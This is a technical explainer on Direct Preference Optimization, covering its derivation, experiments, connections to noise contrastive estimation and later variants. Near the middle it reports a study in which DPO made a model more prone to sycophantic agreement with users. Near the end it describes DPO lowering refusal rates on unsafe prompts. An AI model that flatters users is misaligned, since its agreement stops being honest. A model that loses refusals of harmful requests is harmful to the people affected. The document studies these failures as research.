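DPO and RLHF therefore arrive at the same target distribution if they use the same β and reference model and four other ideal conditions hold.

DPO relies on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry model for some reward. If people prefer B to A 73.1 per cent of the time and C to B 73.1 per cent of the time, then under the model they must prefer C to A 88.1 per cent of the time. If the actual figure is 75 per cent, no reward fits all three comparisons, even though they rank the responses consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each such loop of three comparisons, which gives zero exactly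 when the model holds. It shows that a larger network can reduce other errors but not this one. DPO and an unrestricted reward model would still reach the same best fit, because they minimise the same loss over the same comparisons, but that fit would not reproduce people's choices.

The data must also include enough comparisons. Suppose they include only comparisons between A and C. The loss then fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 2.956, but B could have a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. If C is preferred in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as u grows without limit. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of all possible responses, and often one label per pair, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises. RLHF also relies on generalisation, but its reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training. The original form of DPO does not use new responses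 from the policy.

The network must be able to represent the target policy. If it can't, DPO and reinforcement learning produce different approximations, because DPO minimises classification error on the dataset's pairs, while reinforcement learning minimises a KL divergence measured on the policy's own samples.

Finally, DPO and reinforcement learning are guaranteed to reach the same policy only if both optimise exactly. In practice, developers stop DPO after a few passes through the data, and Ziegler and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning fell short of the optimum.

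Wills and colleagues also show that a policy with a low loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model, nearly as often as possible. The shortfall from the maximum rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an average loss within 0.005 of the minimum puts the rate within ten percentage points of its maximum. But the preferred response need not become the more probable one. If people prefer C to A by 62 to 38, the target at β = 1 raises the ratio of C to A from 0.40 to 0.65, and the policy still gives A more often. Both responses can even lose probability while the preferred one gains relative to the other.

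### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for RLHF.

In the first task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews from their opening words with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward and KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at any given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. No method can beat the optimum for the true reward, so PPO must have failed to reach it.

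The DPO experiments on summarisation used a 6-billion-parameter model and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the model's summaries against human-written ones. A further test applied the same policies to news articles without more training. Temperature here controls the randomness of sampling, and at zero the model always picks its most probable next token.

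| Share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written one | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

Human judges preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts (sampled at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (temperature 0) 58 per cent of the time. The judges agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other, which gives some support to using GPT-4 as a judge.

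The dialogue experiment used about 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The researchers started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate the preferred responses. In GPT-4's judgment, DPO was the only method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset and needed only modest computing power. It did about as well as drawing 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment is weak evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning, because the only PPO policy tested was a publicly available one that the researchers could not get to outperform the original Pythia model.

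Later comparisons mostly favoured reinforcement learning over DPO. Lambert cites several, some of which used the same data for both methods, and describes DPO and its variants as slightly behind. One explanation he gives is that they train on responses from other models or earlier versions of the policy.

### Earlier uses of the formula

Roboticists had used the same closed form for years to find a policy from a known reward. In reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, a robot tries actions and then learns to imitate them, weighting each one exponentially by its reward. Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the reference model in the example and get 500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs. Multiplying each count by exp(reward) gives 500, 815 and 1,478, and a policy that imitates the responses in those proportions is the target distribution.

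In 2010 Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün introduced relative entropy policy search, which caps the KL divergence from earlier behaviour instead of penalising it. The solution is again an exponential, and the multiplier that enforces the cap plays the role of β. In 2019 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues proposed advantage-weighted regression, which replaces the reward with the advantage, meaning how much better an action does than the average in the same situation. The subtracted average depends only on the situation, so subtracting it leaves the target unchanged, which is the same invariance that DPO relies on.

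Rafailov and colleagues credit the closed form to the two regression papers and to two papers on language models, from 2022 and 2023, that Tomasz Korbak co-wrote. Marc Dymetman, who had worked on energy-based text models at Naver since 2019, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The formula therefore reached DPO partly through research explicitly about energy-based models. The DPO paper's statement of contributions also mentions early discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. DPO added the step of solving the formula for the reward and combining the result with the Bradley–Terry model, which removes the partition function.

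The DPO paper does not cite noise contrastive estimation, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, relative entropy policy search, guided cost learning or generative adversarial imitation learning among its 51 references. The last two omissions are more surprising because Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, who co-wrote the paper, had each helped to develop one of those methods. That work may have shaped their thinking, but the paper does not present DPO as a descendant of it. The closest it comes is citing Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, which covers the same exponential form.

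### How developers use DPO now

DPO took several months to catch on after its release in May 2023, while people worked out that it needs unusually low learning rates. Zephyr, an open chatbot released that October, was the first well-known success, and Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 followed. Lambert writes in his book that leading models still use such methods extensively because they are simple. But in *Lecture 6* of a course based on the book, he says that DPO rarely comes up at the frontier, and calls it a path to a solid model but not to the best one. Several recent large models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, were instead made by training specialist models with reinforcement learning and distilling them into a single model.

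Some developers skip preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, since a program can check the answer to every training prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes practitioners who usually go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning, on the grounds that preference tuning works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness.

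Other training pipelines still use DPO as one stage among several. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a single pass of DPO after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning, with each implicit reward divided by the length of the response.

Other developers use online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses during training. *Ministral 3* (2026) sampled two responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. This worked significantly better than training on a fixed dataset and helped prevent responses that never end. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used online DPO alone for its 8-billion-parameter model, but trained the 70-billion-parameter model on fixed pairs first. Online DPO keeps the simple loss but brings back the sampling, and often the reward model, that the original method was designed to avoid.

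*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) brings the labels closer to what the derivation assumes. It weights both possible orders by the reward model's probability for each, instead of declaring a winner. With a probability p for one order, the loss becomes −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), which is lowest when σ(u) = p. At a confidence of 55 per cent, the loss is lowest when the gap u is only about 0.2, whereas a hard label would push the gap upwards indefinitely.

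Some of the data now involves no human judgement. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, reports that further imitation of Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made the model worse. The developers got a useful signal from the same responses by pairing them with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B and training with DPO. The label records which model wrote each response, and on this view the signal comes from the gap in quality between the two. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used the same kind of pairs on a model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO at first lowered that model's accuracy on benchmarks, and the developers had to switch off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks.

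Such pairs can also teach unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after its DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. The loss rewards whatever distinguishes the stronger model's responses from the weaker one's, which apparently includes a greater readiness to agree with the user.

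## Is DPO a form of noise contrastive estimation?

DPO and the ranking form of noise contrastive estimation both train a model by classification, and an unknown partition function cancels in both. Dai and Du therefore liken DPO to ranking NCE with two candidates, one real and one noise. The formulas match when β = 1, but the methods assume different things about where the responses come from, so advice on choosing noise applies only partly to preference data.

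### The two losses

Take ranking NCE with one noise output, the policy π as the model and the reference model as the noise. The probability that y_0 is the real one is then

P(0) = [ π(y_0|x)/π_ref(y_0|x) ] / ( π(y_0|x)/π_ref(y_0|x) + π(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x) )

= σ( log( π(y_0|x)/π_ref(y_0|x) ) − log( π(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x) ) ).

The loss is −log P(0). If y_0 is the preferred response and y_1 the rejected one, this is the DPO loss at β = 1. The reference model appears in the NCE formula to correct for how often the noise produces each response, and in the DPO formula because of the KL penalty.

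At other values of β, DPO multiplies both log-ratios by β. The loss is then ranking NCE for a blend of the policy and the reference model, proportional to π_ref^(1−β) π^β, rather than for the policy itself. If β = 0.5 and the real responses come from the target distribution, training would fit the blend to the target, and the policy would overshoot the target. In the three-response example, C would get a probability of 0.972 instead of 0.801. The rest of the comparison therefore uses β = 1.

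### Two ways to label a pair

To build a dataset for NCE, we would draw one response from the target and one from the reference model, shuffle them, and record which is which. Preference data are collected differently. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, various language models wrote four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored them. None of the responses were sampled from the target, because that would require already having the aligned model that training is meant to produce.

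Both schemes can still lead to the same policy. Under NCE sampling, suppose we see responses a and b without their sources. Either a came from the target and b from the reference model, or the reverse. By Bayes' rule,

P(a came from the target) = π_target(a) π_ref(b) / ( π_target(a) π_ref(b) + π_target(b) π_ref(a) ).

At β = 1 the target is π_ref exp(r)/Z, so every term contains the factor π_ref(a) π_ref(b)/Z. It cancels and leaves

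exp(r(a)) / ( exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ).

This is also the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers a to b. The labels therefore have the same odds in both schemes, and for any given pair the loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds match them:

log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − log( π(b)/π_ref(b) ) = r(a) − r(b).

If this holds for every pair, π/π_ref is proportional to exp(r), and normalising gives the target.

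In NCE, the odds follow from how the responses are sampled, so they are correct only if the real responses come from the target and the noise comes from the reference model. If the noise came from another distribution q and the loss stayed the same, the policy would converge to π_ref π_target/q, normalised. DPO instead assumes that judges choose between responses according to these odds, so the responses can come from any source, provided the comparisons link them all, directly or through other responses.

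The schemes also differ in how often each pair turns up. The table assumes that both judged responses come from the reference model.

| Pair | Frequency, NCE sampling | Frequency, judged pairs | Share of labels favouring the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20.0% | 30.0% | 73.1% |
| A and C | 30.0% | 20.0% | 88.1% |
| B and C | 21.7% | 12.0% | 73.1% |
| The same response twice | 28.3% | 38.0% | no information |

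With unlimited data, the frequencies do not affect the result. With limited data, they determine which differences in reward the policy learns accurately.

### Winners are not samples from the target

It is tempting to treat the preferred responses as NCE's data and the rejected ones as its noise. For judged pairs from the reference model, the share of winners that are y is

2 π_ref(y) × (chance that y beats a random response from the reference model).

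For A, this is 2 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 0.119) = 0.355.

| Response | Reference model | Winners | Losers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.645 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.342 | 0.258 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.304 | 0.096 | 0.529 |

The most common winner is A, the worst response, because the reference model produces it so often. The winners are therefore not samples from the target, and the losers are not samples from the reference model. Larger rewards would not make the winners match the target. Even a response that wins every comparison is at most twice as common among winners as in the reference model, but C is 2.6 times as common in the target as in the reference model.

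DPO still finds the target because it compares each winner with the loser it beat. If we shuffled the dataset so that each winner was paired with a loser from another comparison, DPO would converge to probabilities of 0.211, 0.304 and 0.485 for A, B and C. If we replaced every loser with a fresh sample from the reference model, DPO would converge to the winners' distribution, and A would remain the most common answer.

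DPO is also contrastive in a stricter sense. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) showed that it estimates a density ratio by logistic regression, and *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result. The ratio compares the two possible orders of a pair. The "data" are pairs in the order the judge chose, and the "noise" is the same pairs reversed. DPO learns the judge's odds from this comparison, but turning those odds into a reward requires the Bradley–Terry model.

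Some alignment methods do meet NCE's sampling assumptions. BBox-Adapter, which Dai and Du describe, adapts a large model that developers can reach only through an online service. It trains a small network to compute the energy, using responses of the desired kind as data and the large model's own responses as noise. As in Deng and colleagues' residual models, the large model's probabilities cancel, so the method does not require them.

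Self-play fine-tuning pairs a response from a training set with one from the current model. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note that this method uses the same loss as DPO but does not explicitly assume the Bradley–Terry model. If the current model is also the reference model, the method is ranking NCE, and at β = 1 the ideal policy reproduces the training set's distribution.

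The strong-versus-weak pairs used to train Olmo 3 partly match the NCE setup. As in NCE, the labels record which source produced each response, but the weaker model is not the reference model. At β = 1, the ideal policy is the reference model multiplied by the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's, then normalised. This policy exaggerates the differences between the strong and weak models rather than simply imitating the strong one.

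### Losses built from NCE

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derived two losses from NCE for data in which every response has a score. For the first, InfoNCA, they imagined K responses, one from the target and the others from the reference model. The Bayes argument above then gives the probability that response i is the one from the target:

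s_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α),

where α is a temperature. Nobody has to draw the target sample, because the scores alone determine these probabilities. InfoNCA uses them as soft labels. It minimises −Σ s_i log p_i, where p_i is the same expression with the policy's implicit rewards in place of r/α. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the labels are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. With two responses, as α approaches zero, the better one gets a label of 1 and the loss becomes DPO's.

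The derivation assumes that the other responses come from the reference model, which isn't true of UltraFeedback, where they came from many models. But for any set of responses, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards equal the scores divided by α, up to a constant.

Their second loss, NCA, takes one response at a time and estimates whether it came from the target or the reference model. The probability that it came from the target is

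exp(r/α) / ( Z + exp(r/α) ),

so the partition function comes back, and NCA estimates it from the K responses. In return, NCA sets a level for each implicit reward, whereas DPO and InfoNCA constrain only the differences and can improve while the preferred response becomes less probable. Write s_w and s_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. For a pair without scores, the NCA loss is

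−log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l).

The loss is lowest when s_w = log 2 ≈ 0.693, so training raises the preferred response's score to that value and then stops, but it can keep lowering the rejected response's score without limit.

Estimating Z from a handful of responses makes NCA miss the target distribution. In the three-response example with α = β = 1 and all responses from the reference model, NCA with K = 2 gives C a probability of 0.304, which is its share of the winners. With K = 4 the probability is 0.401, and it approaches the target's 0.529 only as K grows. InfoNCA reaches 0.529 for any K of two or more.

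Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored the first two benchmarks below, and people made the comparisons in the last column.

| Training | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate | Preferred to standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 6.45 | 85.2% | not tested |
| DPO, best response against one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
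| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks, but GPT-4 judged those benchmarks and had also supplied the training scores. Human judges liked DPO with three pairs per prompt about as much as either new loss, so some of the gain probably comes from using all four responses. When the researchers kept the best response and increased the total from two responses to four, the average score over both losses and both benchmarks rose from 81.9 to 83.5.

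On UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning, the differences were larger. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 per cent over eight benchmarks before training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Nearly all of NCA's lead over DPO came from three sets of school-level math problems, and NCA did worse on one of the two coding benchmarks. For the larger Mixtral model, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that NCA suits tasks where good responses are rare and the policy should stay close to them.

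### Estimating density ratios

Takahashi and colleagues wanted a method that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Theirs, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), uses single responses that a judge has marked as good or bad. Write T for log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). RDRO starts from the loss

(average of −log σ(T) over preferred responses) + (average of −log σ(−T) over the reference model's responses).

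This is binary NCE with one noise sample per data point and the reference model as the noise. It needs no trainable constant because the policy is already normalised. The data contain no responses marked as the reference model's, so the method assumes that the reference model is a mixture,

π_ref = α p₊ + (1 − α) p₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses and α is now the share that judges prefer. The second average then splits into one over each group.

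In the three-response example, this assumption holds exactly at α = 0.5, because the average of the winners' and losers' columns is the reference model. But the policy that minimises the loss is p₊, the winners' column. Its expected reward is 0.949, compared with 0.700 for the reference model and 1.350 for the exponential target. RDRO is consistent in that it converges to the distribution of preferred responses, a more modest target than DPO's.

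At α = 0.5, RDRO's loss on paired data equals NCA's pair loss at β = 1. Chen, He and colleagues derived the NCA loss to reach the exponential target, but with two responses per prompt it leads to the winners' distribution.

RDRO revises direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), which Higuchi and Suzuki proposed in 2025. DDRO makes the same mixture assumption but estimates p₋/p₊, which has no upper limit where preferred responses are rare. Higuchi and Suzuki damped the resulting jumps in the gradient with an extra function, but their convergence proof does not cover the damped loss. RDRO instead estimates p₊/π_ref, which cannot exceed 1/α.

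Takahashi and colleagues compared both methods with KTO, an earlier loss that uses single labelled responses and is based on a psychological theory of decisions under risk. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent. In the first dataset, each prompt has one response, either good or bad. In the second, each prompt has a good and a bad response, so DPO could train on the same responses as pairs.

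| Dataset and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One response per prompt, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One response per prompt, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Both responses, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Both responses, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Both responses, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
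| Both responses as pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's clearest gains were on the Llama models with one response per prompt. When pairs were available, DPO did much better than RDRO on the Qwen models and somewhat worse on the Llama models, so dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption brought no consistent advantage. The mixture assumption is also doubtful here. Takahashi and colleagues concede that the share of good responses varies from prompt to prompt, and many of the responses came from models other than the reference model.

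Bregman safety optimization (BSO) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the exponential target but subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response. If C were unsafe and the penalty were 3, its reward would fall from 2 to −1 and its target probability from 0.529 to 0.053. Like DPO, Nguyen and colleagues' method matches the ratio between the two orders of a pair, but it can use any of a family of losses to do so. One of these, logistic regression, gives SafeDPO, an existing method that adds a safety margin to the DPO loss. Others put more weight on pairs in which the safe response won.

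Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 27,000 pairs that had separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In their plots, BSO is more helpful and safer than SafeDPO and three other baselines, according to automatic scoring models. A penalty of 30 worked best for the smaller model, and strong extra weighting made both measures collapse. Large penalties also made training unstable, so the researchers reversed pairs in which an unsafe response had beaten a safe one and dropped pairs with two unsafe responses. After these changes, the labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model for helpfulness, so the proof that BSO finds the safe target does not directly apply to the modified data.

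A further reading comes from information theory. *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF* (2026) describes both RLHF and DPO as maximising a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The bound is named after Donsker and Varadhan and has the form

(average of f over positive samples) − log(average of exp(f) over negative samples),

for any scoring function f. With the reference model's responses as negatives and f = r/β, the second term is log Z, so this is the same exponential form again. The paper swaps the bound for one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and reports that this reduces the late fall in the probability of preferred responses. It also argues that RLHF may not create reasoning ability the base model lacks, since both kinds of sample derive from that model.

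### Choosing the rejected response

The analogy could be most useful as a guide to choosing noise, which should resemble the data. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a rule for choosing rejected responses. They treat the preferred response as a sample from the target and the rejected one as a sample for estimating the partition function. The likelihood gradient requires negatives from the current model, so they used the short sampling runs of contrastive divergence.

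Their method, MC-PO, has several candidate responses for each prompt and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^β.

At β = 1, a candidate whose probability has doubled since training began is four times as likely to be picked as one whose probability has halved. At the first step, all candidates are equally likely to be picked, as in DPO with random negatives. A "hard negative" here is a response that training has made more probable even though another response was better.

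The experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different models. The top response was the preferred one, and the second was discarded to reduce labeling errors, which left five other candidates. The experiments with the Llama Instruct model used newly generated responses instead. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4, with the standard deviation over three runs.

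| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

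The largest gains are on Mistral, where DPO's own results varied most between runs. The gains are smaller on the Instruct model, whose candidates all came from that model and were less diverse. NCA scored below DPO in all six rows, which fits the view that NCA suits reasoning better than general conversation. MC-PO takes about 30 per cent more training time than DPO. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later published MC-PO at the AAAI conference.

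Other experiments in the preprint support the advice to use hard negatives. Always picking the candidate with the lowest weight gave worse and more variable results, while always picking the highest did about as well as sampling when there were five good candidates. Using three random negatives instead of one raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 33.7 to 34.4, while the same change with negatives chosen by MC-PO raised it from 35.8 to 37.4.

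But a rejected response can be too similar to the preferred one. When Chen, Liu and colleagues made each rejected response by swapping two tokens of the preferred one, DPO's win rates fell to 1.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2 per cent on Arena-Hard. In NCE, the advice to use noise similar to the data applies to the noise distribution as a whole, not to damaged copies of each data point. Hinton's contrastive divergence did use distorted copies, but the model's own sampler produced them, so they showed where the model was wrong. Random token swaps don't show this, and they make DPO lower the probability of a text almost identical to the one whose probability it should raise. When the swapped copy was only one of several candidates, MC-PO scored 29.0 and 58.1 per cent on the two benchmarks, compared with 23.6 and 50.5 for random selection.

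The theory behind MC-PO is looser than these results. The top-ranked of seven responses is not a sample from the target. The method also counts hard negatives twice, first by picking them more often and then by giving their pairs a larger weight in the DPO loss, whereas the likelihood gradient counts them once. For an online version, Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the gradient of log Z is unbiased if the preferred response comes from the current model. But if that response were a random sample from the model, the upward push on it would on average cancel the downward push on the negatives, and the policy would learn nothing. In practice they generate several responses and a judge picks the best, so the learning signal comes from the judge's selection. This version matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 72.6 per cent, and beat it on Arena-Hard by 77.7 to 73.3.

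The analogy also leaves out errors by the judge. In NCE, a negative is never mislabelled, however good it looks, because the label records where it came from. In preference data, the hardest negatives are often nearly as good as the preferred response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two equally good responses should each win half the time, but in a dataset that always marks the top-ranked one as the winner, it wins every time. Chen, Liu and colleagues removed the candidates most affected by this problem when they discarded the second-ranked response. A reasonable rule for DPO is therefore to choose rejected responses that are likely under the policy but that the judge can still reliably identify as worse.

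## What happens to the partition function?

Z(x) cancels in DPO because the loss subtracts one implicit reward from another for the same prompt. This avoids an intractable sum over all possible responses. But Z(x) also depends on the rewards of responses missing from the training data, so a loss without it does not determine their probabilities. Losses that use one response at a time cannot cancel Z(x), so their designers have had to estimate or replace it.

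### Three different sums

Alignment papers use "partition function" for three sums that behave differently, and some explanations of DPO's failures mix them up.

The policy's own normaliser, Σ π(y|x), equals 1 throughout training because a language model turns its next-token scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum.

The partition function of a reward is Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), which is 2.793 for responses A, B and C at β = 1. Its value depends on where zero is placed on the reward scale. Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies Z(x) by about 22,000 without changing the target distribution.

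The implicit reward, r̂(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), has a normaliser too. Putting it into the same formula gives

Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ π(y|x) = 1.

This holds for every policy, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Training can't move the sum away from 1, so drift in the sum can't cause DPO's failures.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose we train on many comparisons of A and B, but none that include C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer B 73.1 per cent of the time, and the loss is lowest when the policy makes B 1.631 times as probable as A. The table gives the average loss on these comparisons and the KL-regularised objective J for several policies at β = 1.

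| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| C gains | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.737 | 0.582 | 0.936 |
| C loses | 0.350 | 0.571 | 0.079 | 0.582 | 0.560 |
| C stays the same | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.582 | 0.798 |
| Target distribution | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.582 | 1.027 |

All these policies except the reference model have the lowest possible loss. Yet the policy that takes probability from C does worse on the objective than no training. If C were a harmful answer with a reward of −10, the policy that gives it a probability of 0.737 would still have the same loss.

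Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, proved more generally that if the comparisons never include some response, DPO's minimiser, if it has one, is not unique. Given a policy with the lowest loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the other responses by the same factor below 1 and give the leftover probability to the missing response. This doesn't change the ratios among the responses in the data, so the loss stays the same. Real datasets always leave out responses, so which lowest-loss policy training reaches depends on how the network generalises.

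### Likelihood displacement

In the policy where C gains, the probability of the preferred response B has fallen from 0.300 to 0.163. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

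Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the imitation training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten randomly chosen prompts.

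| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none reported |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case. The harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. The results were similar without the earlier imitation training.

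The same thing happened in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

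A fall in the preferred responses is not a fault in itself, because the target distribution can require one. At the target, the log-probability of a response changes by (r(x,y) − β log Z(x))/β. The average over the preferred responses is therefore

( mean reward of preferred responses − β log Z(x) ) / β.

If the pairs come from the reference model in the three-response example, the preferred responses have a mean reward of 0.949. Since log Z is 1.027 at β = 1, perfect training lowers their average log-probability by 0.078. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 1.839 and the average falls by 8.9. This displacement is harmless because the probability goes to C, the best response. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement is often harmless there too. The fall in refusals was harmful because the probability went to responses that are rarer under the target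 than under the reference model.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues explain the direction of the shift by how language models represent text. A model summarises the text so far as a hidden vector h, and the score of each next token z is the inner product of h with that token's vector, W_z. When both responses are single tokens, the softmax normaliser cancels in the DPO loss, just as Z(x) does. The gap between their log-probabilities is then h · (W_preferred − W_rejected), so training pushes h along this difference. That raises the score of every token whose vector points the same way, whether or not the token appears in the data.

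For example, each token could have a vector of two numbers, with the first positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. If "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0), subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0.2, −1). This difference points slightly towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. If h moves by ten times this difference, the score of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 12.4, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" is then far ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, but if the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.17, while that of "Yes" has risen from 0.08 to 0.83.

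For longer responses, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It equals H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊, where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback that differed in CHES score. The higher the scores in a subset, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall.

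Keeping only the 5 per cent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again, so filtering discards most of the dataset. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less than with filtering.

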